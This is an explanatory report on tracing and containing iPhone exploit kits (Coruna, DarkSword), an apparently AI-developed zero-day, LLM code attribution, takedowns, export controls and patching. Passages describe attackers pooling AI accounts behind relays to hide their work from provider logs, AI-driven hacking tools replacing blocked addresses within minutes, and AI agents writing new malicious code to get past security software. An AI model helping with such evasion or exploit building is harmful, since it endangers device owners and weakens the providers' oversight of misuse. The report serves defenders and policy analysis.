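Some groups make such records harder to interpret. UNC5673, which Google links to China, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single relay. Several people's requests can then reach a provider through one account, and one person's work can be split across three companies' logs. UNC6201, which Google also links to China, tried to use a script that registers paid accounts and immediately cancels them. A search of the logs might then lead only to a relay or a throwaway account.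 Google thinks providers can learn to recognise relays from their network traffic.

Logs are more useful against malware that keeps calling a model. PROMPTSPY, an Android spyware program, sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap. Each request goes through Google, which disabled the assets behind the operation.

### Code, names and servers

Investigators can sometimes distinguish a kit's makers from its users by comparing several copies. Google Threat Intelligence Group compared different users' copies of DarkSword and concluded that the shared logic came from the kit's developers, and that features found in only one copy, such as PARS Defense's extra checks on the visitor's phone, were probably that user's additions.

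The same method suggests that the developers wrote GHOSTBLADE, the data-stealing payload that UNC6353 used in Ukraine. GHOSTBLADE matches the coding style of the kit's libraries and is tightly integrated with them, unlike the other two users' payloads. If Google is right, the code that looked model-written may already have been in the kit when UNC6353 got it. Lookout raised that possibility too, but also suggested that UNC6353 had bought the kit and used AI to add features to it.

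Names inside exploit code can help connect one file to another, but they are weak evidence of which country the code came from. iVerify says the name DarkSword comes from a label in the code that steals Wi-Fi passwords. GHOSTBLADE refers to a missing function called "startSandworm". Sandworm is the usual name for a Russian military hacking group, but Google suspects that here it is a codename for another exploit. The wallet-stealing payload in Coruna uses the word "lazarus" to generate addresses for its back-up servers. Lazarus is a well-known North Korean hacking group, but Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes the payload to criminals operating from China.

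The language of an exploit's comments is also weak evidence of its origin. Pazukhin and Avraham, who studied DarkSword's leaked source code, warn that its Russian comments don't identify a state, because people in many countries speak Russian. They add that attackers can choose their servers to mislead investigators.

Servers were nevertheless the best evidence of who was using DarkSword in Ukraine. Lookout searched for web addresses related to the one UNC6353 had used to deliver Coruna, and found a similar address with the same registrar, registration date and name servers. This address was delivering DarkSword through a Ukrainian court's website, which had earlier carried Coruna. So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, and faking them would have required planning from the day of registration.

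This evidence ties two campaigns to one operator but does not identify the operator. Lookout found no connection between UNC6353 and any other known group, and considered the possibility that it was a criminal proxy working for Russia. Servers can also shut down before investigators have collected everything. The one delivering Coruna in Ukraine shut down when Google had only some of the browser exploits, and Google got the complete kit months later from a different user.

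### Where Coruna came from

The first public argument that Coruna was American relied partly on language. Google had noted that the exploits' documentation was in native English. Rocky Cole, an iVerify co-founder who has spent years around the US defence industry, said that some comments resembled the insider jokes of a US-based programmer, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack*. The language is weak evidence of American origin, because the US defence industry and its allies employ native English speakers from several countries. For example, Peter Williams, who ran the exploit developer Trenchant, is Australian, according to Komersant's *Washington slaps sanctions on Russian hackers*.

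iVerify also compared the kit with earlier tools. iVerify (2026) found similarities to frameworks developed by groups affiliated with the US government, and said it had "some evidence" that Coruna was a leaked US government framework. Its announcement did not name the frameworks, so readers could not check the comparison. Cole's own confidence varied within a single webinar. He called it "very likely" that someone had developed the tool by or for the US government, and later called a US origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

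The strongest technical evidence is that two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that the operators of an older campaign, Operation Triangulation, had used as zero-days. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered and named that campaign in 2023, after finding spyware on the iPhones of dozens of its own employees. The Russian government blamed the United States, and the US National Security Agency declined to comment.

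Sharing two flaws with Triangulation doesn't prove much. By 2026 the details of both flaws had long been public, and other researchers had written exploits for them without seeing Triangulation's code. On 6 March, three days after Google's report, Kaspersky rejected the attribution to the US government, according to The Daily Perspective's *Inside the Coruna Mystery* (2026).

Kaspersky's researchers then downloaded Coruna from web addresses in Google's report that still worked. On 26 March, Kaspersky (2026) announced that one of the kit's five kernel exploits, which attack the core of the iPhone's operating system, was an updated version of the exploit used in Triangulation. The other four shared its code, and two of them were written after Kaspersky exposed the campaign.

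The case is much stronger because the old exploit contains checks that only the newer ones need. It checks for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in late 2023, although Apple had fixed the flaws it uses months earlier. Kaspersky's technical analysis concludes that the developers built all five exploits from the same source code, so checks added for the newer ones also ended up in the old one.

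An outsider who had read about Triangulation's methods could have imitated them, but would have had little reason to reproduce an exploit this way and would have needed source code that was never public. Kaspersky therefore says it is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because a skilled buyer or thief with the source code could also have extended it. Kaspersky was a victim of Triangulation and comes from a country that blames the US government for it, yet its analysis names no country or company as the maker.

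The link to a specific company came from two former employees of L3Harris, who told TechCrunch that Trenchant, the contractor's exploit unit, had developed Coruna at least in part. Both knew about the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to discuss them. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), which quotes the report, says it shows that Coruna is "definitely of US origin". Two anonymous accounts are too little evidence for that certainty, even if they fit the code and iVerify's comparison.

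The same post describes as speculation TechCrunch's theory that the US lost control of the kit because Williams sold it. Williams did sell stolen Trenchant tools to a Russian broker, and he stole from 2022 to 2025, a period that includes Coruna's last known updates. The US Treasury says the broker, Operation Zero, resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk. UNC6353, Coruna's second known user, is probably Russian.

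But Treasury did not name that buyer, and it made its announcement the week before Coruna became public. Treasury counted at least eight stolen tools and Coruna contains 23 exploits, but the two counts can't be compared directly because a "tool" could mean one exploit or a whole kit. The theory would also have to be consistent with Coruna's first known user, a surveillance company's customer who had it months before Google saw it in Ukraine. In March, Google still called the route "unclear".

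The shared code is well established, and Trenchant's involvement is credible but depends on anonymous witnesses. Williams's role in the leak is a plausible guess. Even if Trenchant wrote the kit, that would not prove that the US government carried out Operation Triangulation, because Trenchant also made its products for selected allies.

### The AI-developed zero-day of May 2026

In its May report on the criminals' zero-day exploit, by contrast, Google is confident that an AI model helped but doesn't name the model or the criminals.

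The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which released a patch.

Google relied mainly on the script's style, which it saw as typical of language models. The script had many explanatory notes, detailed help menus and tidy, textbook-like formatting. It also gave the flaw an invented severity score. Professional programmers write notes and help menus too, but criminals have little reason to put so much teaching material in a private attack script.

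Google concluded from this and the exploits' content, with "high confidence", that the criminals had used a model both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. Google also pointed to the kind of flaw, which was an exception the tool's developer had written into the login rules that contradicted their purpose. Google says traditional scanners tend to miss such mistakes and language models are good at spotting them, but human reviewers can find them too.

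Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini. It is well placed to check its own model, but it can't search Anthropic's or OpenAI's records, and a model running on the criminals' own hardware would have left no records with any provider. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) confirms that the model remained unidentified.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called this the first confirmed case of its kind. "Confirmed" overstates the evidence, since nobody has published a log, a confession or a watermark match. The article also reports that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered with its use, so Google's discovery may not have been the only thing that prevented a mass attack.

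Google was more tentative about the comments in Coruna's wallet-stealing payload, which it said only "might be LLM-generated".

### Recognising an author from code alone

Researchers train a classifier on thousands of programs whose authors they know, then use it to predict who wrote a program that was not in the training data. The classifier can compare many features at once, including the program's structure, which doesn't change when someone deletes the comments.

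Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, collected 32,000 C programs written by eight models. Their classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy, and identified the correct model among five with 95.4% accuracy.

A team with some of the same members tested more candidate models in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025). They used 50,000 programs from 20 models and made four altered versions of each. JavaScript is relevant because the leaked DarkSword files are written in it.

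| Candidate models | Accuracy | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 94.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 88.5% | 5% |

Tihanyi and colleagues report that they could still attribute code to the model that wrote it after removing comments, shortening names and heavily transforming it. This suggests that models differ in how they organise a program, so a criminal couldn't hide the model's identity just by removing surface features such as emoji.

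These figures don't apply directly to a recovered exploit. The JavaScript programs were ordinary server software, and an exploit may be much shorter, with most of its content determined by the flaw it targets. Each program also came from one known model, while an attacker might combine code from two models and a person.

A bigger problem is that a classifier trained to choose among 20 models will normally choose one of them even if another model wrote the file. Suppose a quarter of the exploits an investigator collects come from models outside those 20. If the classifier is right about 88.5% of the rest, it will name the right model for 0.75 × 0.885, or about 66%, of all the exploits. A classifier that can answer "none of these" would avoid some of the errors but would also reject some files it could have identified.

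Restricted models make it harder to complete the list. The JavaScript collection contains an average of 2,500 programs per model. Only Anthropic and its approved users can generate that many with Mythos 5.2, so an independent investigator would need their help to train a classifier to recognize its code. Developers also release new models every few months, and people modify open-weight ones, so the list would soon be out of date.

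It is also possible to identify a human programmer from their code, at least under favourable conditions. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, picked the right author from 1,600 candidates 94% of the time. They used entries in a programming contest, where many people solve the same problems and each leaves several samples of undisguised work. People who write exploits for a living rarely publish any under their own names, so investigators would have few such samples to compare.

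Disguising code can defeat this kind of classifier. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), Quiring, Maier and Rieck automatically altered code from 204 programmers without changing what it did. The accuracy of two attribution methods fell from over 88% to 1%. The alterations could also make one programmer's code resemble another's, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base an accusation on a match. The test covered human authors and older classifiers, so it doesn't show how easily a criminal could fool the 2025 methods.

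A stylistic match is therefore best used as a lead. If a classifier points to a Claude model, Anthropic has a reason to search its logs, which could contain evidence that doesn't depend on style.

### Whether attribution deters anyone

Attribution lets people punish those responsible. An AI developer can close an account, a prosecutor can bring charges, and a government can impose sanctions. The threat of these penalties might also deter others, depending on who they are and what they have to lose.

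Approved users of restricted models have plenty to lose. They have given the developer their names or their employer's, and they know the developer keeps records. Williams's prison sentence should worry anyone in a similar job, though it came only after the tools had reached the broker. His contracts and payments were much better evidence of a sale than anything in the code.

The case also led to sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. According to Baker McKenzie, this was the first enforcement action under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a US law against stealing trade secrets. The sanctions block the targets' property under US jurisdiction and generally prohibit Americans from dealing with them, so they may have little effect on a Russian broker with no American assets or customers.

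Account bans do little to deter a group that can register new accounts automatically, and they have no effect on someone running an open-weight model at home.

The makers of Triangulation also appear to have kept working after their campaign became public. Kaspersky exposed it in June 2023 and the Russian government blamed the US, but a developer whose customer is its own government has little to fear from a foreign accusation. If Kaspersky's analysis of Coruna is right, the developers went on to write two more kernel exploits and add support for the iPhones and Macs that Apple released that autumn.

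Tracing an exploit to its maker is least useful against people who receive it third-hand. Identifying DarkSword's developers would not reveal who put the kit on fake preorder pages in October, and punishing the developers would not take it away from the people who did. Investigators have to trace each of those operators separately, through the evidence they left in servers, domain registrations and stolen cryptocurrency.

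A mistaken accusation can also do harm. Copied code, a borrowed name or a pooled account could implicate an innocent tester, while the person who leaked the file keeps their access. Evidence that an approved user's account generated the exploit isn't enough to justify a ban or a criminal charge. The developer or prosecutor should also have evidence that the user passed the file on, such as a payment or transfer record.

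## Takedowns, trade bans, detection and patches

Once strangers have copies of an exploit, nobody can get them all back. Websites can still delete public copies, governments can restrict sales, and security companies can help people recognise an attack. But the maker of the vulnerable software can usually do the most by fixing the flaw.

### GitHub's rules on exploit code

Many researchers publish exploits on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub's current rules grew out of a dispute in March 2021, when attackers were breaking into Exchange email servers through flaws that Microsoft had just patched. A researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted a proof of concept, and GitHub removed it. According to CyberScoop, GitHub explained that the code was for a recently disclosed vulnerability under active attack. Reinhardt's *GitHub banned the researcher dropping Windows zero-days* quotes Dave Kennedy of the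 security company TrustedSec, who objected that GitHub had deleted research on its own parent company's product after the patch was out.

Three months later, GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly allowed exploit code posted for research and set out a right of appeal. Under the current rules, GitHub assumes that people who post such code mean well. It forbids using the site to directly support an unlawful attack, for example by delivering malware to victims. In rare cases of "very widespread abuse", it may restrict a particular copy, usually by making visitors log in to see it, with removal as a last resort. GitHub says these restrictions are temporary where feasible and aren't meant to permanently remove an exploit or its copies from the site.

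These rules are meant to interrupt attacks that use GitHub's own servers. They are poorly suited to DarkSword because the operators who used the leaked kit served it from their own websites. GitHub does not appear to have announced any action on the DarkSword files. TechCrunch asked Microsoft about them in March 2026 and got no immediate reply, according to 9to5Mac's *DarkSword exploit, which affects outdated versions of iOS, leaks on GitHub*. Removing the files might have kept a few latecomers from finding the kit, but iVerify's Matthias Frielingsdorf estimated that anyone who had them could put them on a server "in a couple minutes to hours".

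GitHub was stricter in another case two months later. Between early April and mid-May, a researcher using the name Nightmare-Eclipse published six exploits for Windows flaws without coordinating with Microsoft, and complained about how the company had treated earlier reports. GitHub closed the researcher's account around 23 May without giving a reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits*. Cyber Security News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026) reports that a copy stayed up on the rival site GitLab until GitLab suspended the researcher's account there on 26 May. Reinhardt writes that attackers had already used three of the six exploits, and that copies were circulating on Telegram before GitHub acted.

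Three of the exploits were in use, so GitHub had a reasonable case for restricting them. But its published rules suggest putting the code behind a login page, and closing the whole account was much harsher. GitHub didn't explain the closure, and it needed to because the exploits embarrassed its owner.

### CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX

An owner who withdraws a tool voluntarily faces the same problem with copies. CyberStrikeAI is a program that lets an AI model run more than 100 security tools. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* attributes it to a developer in China. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the project in September 2026 and discontinued the open-source version on 26 November because attackers were using it. ThreatBook now offers a closed edition only to verified enterprises, so the withdrawal also suits its business.

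Before the removal, GitHub users had made more than 1,300 forks of CyberStrikeAI, which are copies kept under their own accounts. GitHub doesn't delete a public project's forks when the owner deletes the original. Independent forks were still online at the end of November, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

Better figures exist for ARTEX, a similar tool whose author took it off GitHub on 8 October. An English translation appeared there the same day. Researchers at the security company Intezer counted the ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of the 8,427 they found, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Between 900 and 1,300 new panels appeared each week after the withdrawal, compared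 with fewer than ten a week in August.

The count includes many panels that belong to researchers and authorised testers, and a panel that moves to a new address counts twice. The withdrawal probably didn't cause the growth, since reports of ARTEX attacks were publicising the tool widely in the same weeks. Still, the figures show that removing the original did not come close to stopping the tool's spread.

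Cox (2026), in *I'm not going to remove the repository*, found several people still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November. The FBI had warned ten days earlier that attackers were using forks, archived copies and a paid edition. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that one package, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a back door that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. Getting a tool from strangers is risky for a criminal, but thousands of people evidently accepted that risk.

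ARTEX contains no AI model, so the user has to connect one. Unless the user runs an open-weight model, an AI company can still refuse their requests or close their account, which would not stop someone from using a finished exploit.

### The campaign against cracked Cobalt Strike

The most successful takedown campaign on record targeted servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, the attack-simulation tool whose copies carry a customer number. Cracked copies had become a standard tool for ransomware gangs. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, the tool's maker Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for healthcare organisations, to disrupt the servers. Microsoft said that ransomware families associated with cracked copies had been linked to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations.

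Police forces joined in. In one week of June 2024, they reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, in an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency and coordinated by Europol. By the end of the week, the providers had taken down 593 (86%).

Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80% in two years. It also said the partners had seized more than 200 domains and were taking servers down, on average, within a week of detection in the United States and within two weeks worldwide. Fortra sells the product and helped run the campaign, and no outside body seems to have checked the 80% figure. That figure also measures visible copies, not attacks. Criminals can switch to similar tools, including free ones such as Sliver, so any fall in ransomware attacks was presumably much smaller.

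Cobalt Strike was a good target for takedowns because its users need a server online for as long as they control a victim's machines. Investigators can scan for that server and have it shut down, then do the same with its replacement. They can't scan for a saved exploit until someone uses it.

Exploit kits need servers during an attack, but some operators replace them too fast for takedowns to work. *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Censys found seven servers with the same DarkSword login page on 30 July, five of which had not existed a week earlier. Even at Fortra's reported speed, a takedown might come after the operator had switched servers.

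The court case also relied on copyright, since a cracked copy infringes the maker's rights. US courts require a human author for copyright, so a company whose model wrote an exploit unaided might have no copyright claim against people who copied it.

### Export controls on intrusion software

The main international rules on selling exploits come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on the weapons and dual-use goods that need an export licence. It isn't a treaty, and each country applies it through its own laws. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a device's defences to take data or run someone else's instructions.

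The controls cover systems for generating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. The part of Coruna that chose an exploit and delivered it to the phone would plausibly need an export licence. A single exploit file probably wouldn't, though the research behind it might.

Security researchers thought even this was too broad. When the United States proposed its version in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences to do ordinary security work, which often involves discussing flaws with colleagues abroad. The US government dropped the proposal and renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technical information exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to an attack. The US rule that took effect in March 2022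 lets companies send most controlled items to most countries without an individual licence, with tighter limits on government buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

US export rules also generally exclude software that anyone can get freely. Selling an exploit kit privately to one foreign buyer may therefore require a licence, while posting the same kit on a public website may not. This exclusion makes some sense as protection for research, but it means the rules barely apply to a leak like DarkSword's.

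Membership is another weakness. China doesn't belong to the Arrangement. Russia does, and since the members decide by consensus, it can block changes.

### Sanctions and the Pall Mall Process

Sanctions can reach a particular seller who ignores export rules. Those against Operation Zero, the Russian broker in the Williams case, also put anyone who does certain kinds of business with it at risk of penalties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. That could make foreign banks and suppliers wary even if the broker has no American customers. The Treasury sanctioned a second brokerage on the same day, CyberScoop reports.

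Brokers can try to avoid sanctions. Operation Zero's owner has apparently founded a new company in the United Arab Emirates to do so. Sanctions can also only discourage future deals, and whoever bought Williams's tools before February 2026 still has them.

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the harm done by commercial spyware and hacking tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the first signatories included 25 countries and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. In April 2025 more than 20 states backed a voluntary code of practice on how governments should buy, use and oversee such tools.

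Both iPhone kits were spreading among new users that same year. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Access Now, told CyberScoop that exploits will keep getting out while the industry has no effective regulation. Coruna's first known user was a customer of a surveillance company, so a voluntary code could still help if it led governments to choose suppliers more carefully. There is no public evidence yet that it has.

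### What state AI laws cover

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027) regulate AI developers, but neither restricts an exploit after a model has written it.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, but the law sets no similar requirement for dangerous files a model has produced. A developer could voluntarily include rules for storing exploits.

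The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A stolen exploit would seldom qualify. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a thief who ran a stolen exploit by hand would not count, however much damage it did. The RAISE Act is similar but sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours.

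Ordinary computer-crime law applies to people who use the file, whether or not an AI model wrote it. Some countries also punish suppliers. In Britain it is an offence to supply a hacking tool while believing that someone is likely to use it in a computer crime. Such laws are hard to enforce against an anonymous uploader or an operator in another country.

### Whether bans on exploit code hinder defence

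Many security researchers oppose broad bans on exploit code because they run it to check whether systems are vulnerable and whether patches work, and study it to write detection rules. Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that removing the Exchange code in 2021 kept defenders from analysing it while attackers carried on. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, argued that a public exploit can prompt organisations to install a patch.

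Legal threats can also damage relations with the people who find flaws. A researcher who expects a lawsuit may stop reporting flaws, or sell them to a broker. In May 2026 Microsoft threatened Nightmare-Eclipse with criminal charges, and experienced researchers criticised the company sharply, according to Notebookcheck's *Microsoft faces security community backlash over Nightmare Eclipse*. The Record reports that Microsoft later said it had "no intention to pursue action" against researchers who find and publish vulnerabilities, and admitted that some of its dealings with them had fallen short.

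Supporters of restrictions reply that publishing an exploit helps attackers as well as defenders. Tavis Ormandy, then a researcher at Google's Project Zero, conceded this in 2021 but argued that the benefits were greater. Most defenders also don't need the exploit. A hospital's IT staff, for example, need to know which version is vulnerable, how to fix it and what an attack looks like. Specialists who do need the code can get it privately.

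The case for restricting exploit code is strongest when there is no patch. Public pressure to update achieves nothing if no update exists, and three of Nightmare-Eclipse's six flaws were still unpatched in late May. After a patch, the code is more useful to defenders, and attackers can often rebuild it anyway. A broad ban therefore looks unwise, since it would stop a lot of legitimate work and leave the forks and mirrors online. A temporary restriction on exploits for unpatched flaws would hinder defenders much less.

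### Signatures and blocked domains

Defenders can often block an exploit they can't delete. The simplest way to detect one is by its hash, which security software computes for each file it scans and checks against a list of known bad hashes. This almost never flags a harmless file, but it misses any edited copy. A pattern rule matches distinctive pieces of text or code, so it can detect an edited copy that still contains them. Other tools block connections to web addresses that attackers are known to use.

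When Google Threat Intelligence Group announced Coruna in March 2026, it published hashes of 20 payload files, more than 50 web addresses that had delivered the kit, 27 domains for the payload's control servers and two pattern rules. Google also added every site it had identified to Safe Browsing, a list that Chrome, Safari and other browsers use to warn people before they open a dangerous page. That protected many people who had never heard of Coruna, including some who hadn't updated their phones.

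The parts of the release stay useful for different lengths of time. The hashes identify one criminal group's wallet-stealing payload, so they stop being useful if a new owner keeps the exploits but replaces the payload. The addresses stop being useful when the attackers move to new ones. If its control servers failed, the payload could generate back-up domain names using a fixed formula, so a defender who knew the formula could work out the names and block them in advance.

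DarkSword's operators changed domains almost daily but kept the same login page for their control panel, so Censys could find new servers by searching for that page's hash. Censys recommends tracking such pages instead of domains.

AI tools make lists of hashes and addresses go out of date faster. ReversingLabs studied 184 versions of ARTEX and found that the tool's agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes, according to The Hacker News. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that in attacks observed by Italy's cybersecurity agency, AI agents sometimes wrote new malicious code on the spot to get past security software. Rules based on behaviour stay useful longer. For example, a burst of sign-in attempts exactly one second apart looks suspicious whichever address it comes from.

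### FireEye's stolen tools

A company that loses control of its own exploits can write detection rules sooner than anyone else, because it still has the originals. On 8 December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that a state-backed attacker had stolen the tools it used to test clients' defences. The same day it published more than 300 detection rules for them on GitHub, in formats that common security products could read. It also listed 16 known vulnerabilities that its customers should patch first.

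FireEye didn't know whether the thief planned to use the tools or publish them, and at that point it had seen no sign of either. It released detection rules immediately, which made the tools less useful in both cases. It did this without publishing the tools, which is some evidence against the view that defenders always need the exploit code.

An AI developer or a Red Team customer could prepare such rules for each exploit it stores and release them within hours of a theft. The decision to release would be harder if the exploit used an unpatched flaw, because a detailed rule could show other attackers where to look. FireEye's rules revealed no new vulnerability because none of its stolen tools contained a zero-day. The owner of a zero-day exploit would have to warn the software's maker first, and perhaps give the rule only to security companies until a patch was ready.

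Detection also left the underlying flaws unfixed. Within weeks, the security company Qualys found about 7.5 million instances of the flaws on FireEye's list in its own customers' systems. Over 99% came from eight flaws in Microsoft software, and Microsoft had already released patches for all eight.

### Why one patch disables every copy

An exploit depends on a particular flaw in the target software. Once a patch fixes that flaw on a device, the exploit no longer works there, even if the attacker renames the file or changes the payload. The patch works whether the attacker bought the exploit, stole it or downloaded it from GitHub, so it also protects the device against copies that takedowns miss.

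Suppose 1,000 people hold an exploit that works on 100 million phones. If takedowns and arrests remove 99% of the copies, ten people can still attack all 100 million phones, and any of them can make more copies. If 99% of owners install a patch, the 1,000 people can attack only the remaining one million phones.

The maker can stop an exploit chain from taking over a phone by patching any one flaw that the chain needs, even if the chain uses several, as DarkSword did with six. But an attacker can repair the chain by finding a substitute for the patched flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that the groups using Coruna had acquired techniques they could reuse with newly found flaws.

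A patch also can't undo an earlier break-in. It doesn't recover stolen passwords or cryptocurrency, and it may not remove software the attacker already installed.

AI hasn't changed how patches work. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote in its December 2026 guide to ARTEX and similar tools that these tools change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the vulnerabilities attackers target. Otto reports that Canada's government, after finding AI agents being used against it, said it might take some public websites offline while it installed patches. Taking a site offline interrupts service, but it protects the unpatched server from remote attack.

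### Apple's fixes for older iPhones

On 11 March 2026, eight days after Google's report on Coruna, Apple released emergency updates for phones too old to run recent versions of iOS. The updates, iOS 15.8.7 and iOS 16.7.15, covered models as old as the 2015 iPhone 6s. Companies rarely patch phones of that age. Rocky Cole of iVerify told CyberScoop that the fear was that an exploit could spread from phone to phone by text message.

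DarkSword mainly threatened newer phones still running iOS 18. AppleInsider lists iOS 18.7.3 and iOS 26.3 as containing all the necessary fixes. In late March, however, Cole said Apple had not made the same special effort for iOS 18 as it had for the older systems. Apple released more patches for iOS 18 around the start of April, which helped people who didn't want to move to iOS 26. By then, CISA had added the flaws DarkSword exploited to the list of vulnerabilities that US federal agencies must patch.

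Up to a quarter of iPhones were running some version of iOS 18 when DarkSword leaked. That is the best public figure for exposure, though it overstates the share at risk. Apple hasn't said how many people installed the March and April updates, so nobody outside the company can tell how many phones remain vulnerable. Attackers were still setting up DarkSword pages in October, which suggests they expected to find vulnerable phones.

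For Coruna, at least, every iPhone that can run a version the kit attacks can also install iOS 15.8.7 or later. So the phones still at risk belong to people who have not installed the update, perhaps because they don't know about it or have no storage space left.

### Devices that get no patch

Many other products never get an update like Apple's, and exploits for them can keep working for as long as the products are in use. The owner of an unsupported router, medical device or old server can disconnect it from the internet or put it behind a firewall that blocks the known attack. Both measures protect only against attacks that come by the expected route, and a firewall rule may miss a modified exploit.

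iPhones have a stronger stopgap called Lockdown Mode, which turns off features that attackers often abuse. Google recommended it to people who couldn't update, because Coruna gives up when it detects the mode. Apple said it works against DarkSword too, and Krapiva knew of no case in which spyware had infected a phone that was using it.

Lockdown Mode requires iOS 16 or later, so the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7 can't use it. Their owners depend on Apple to keep patching iOS 15, and Apple could stop at any time.
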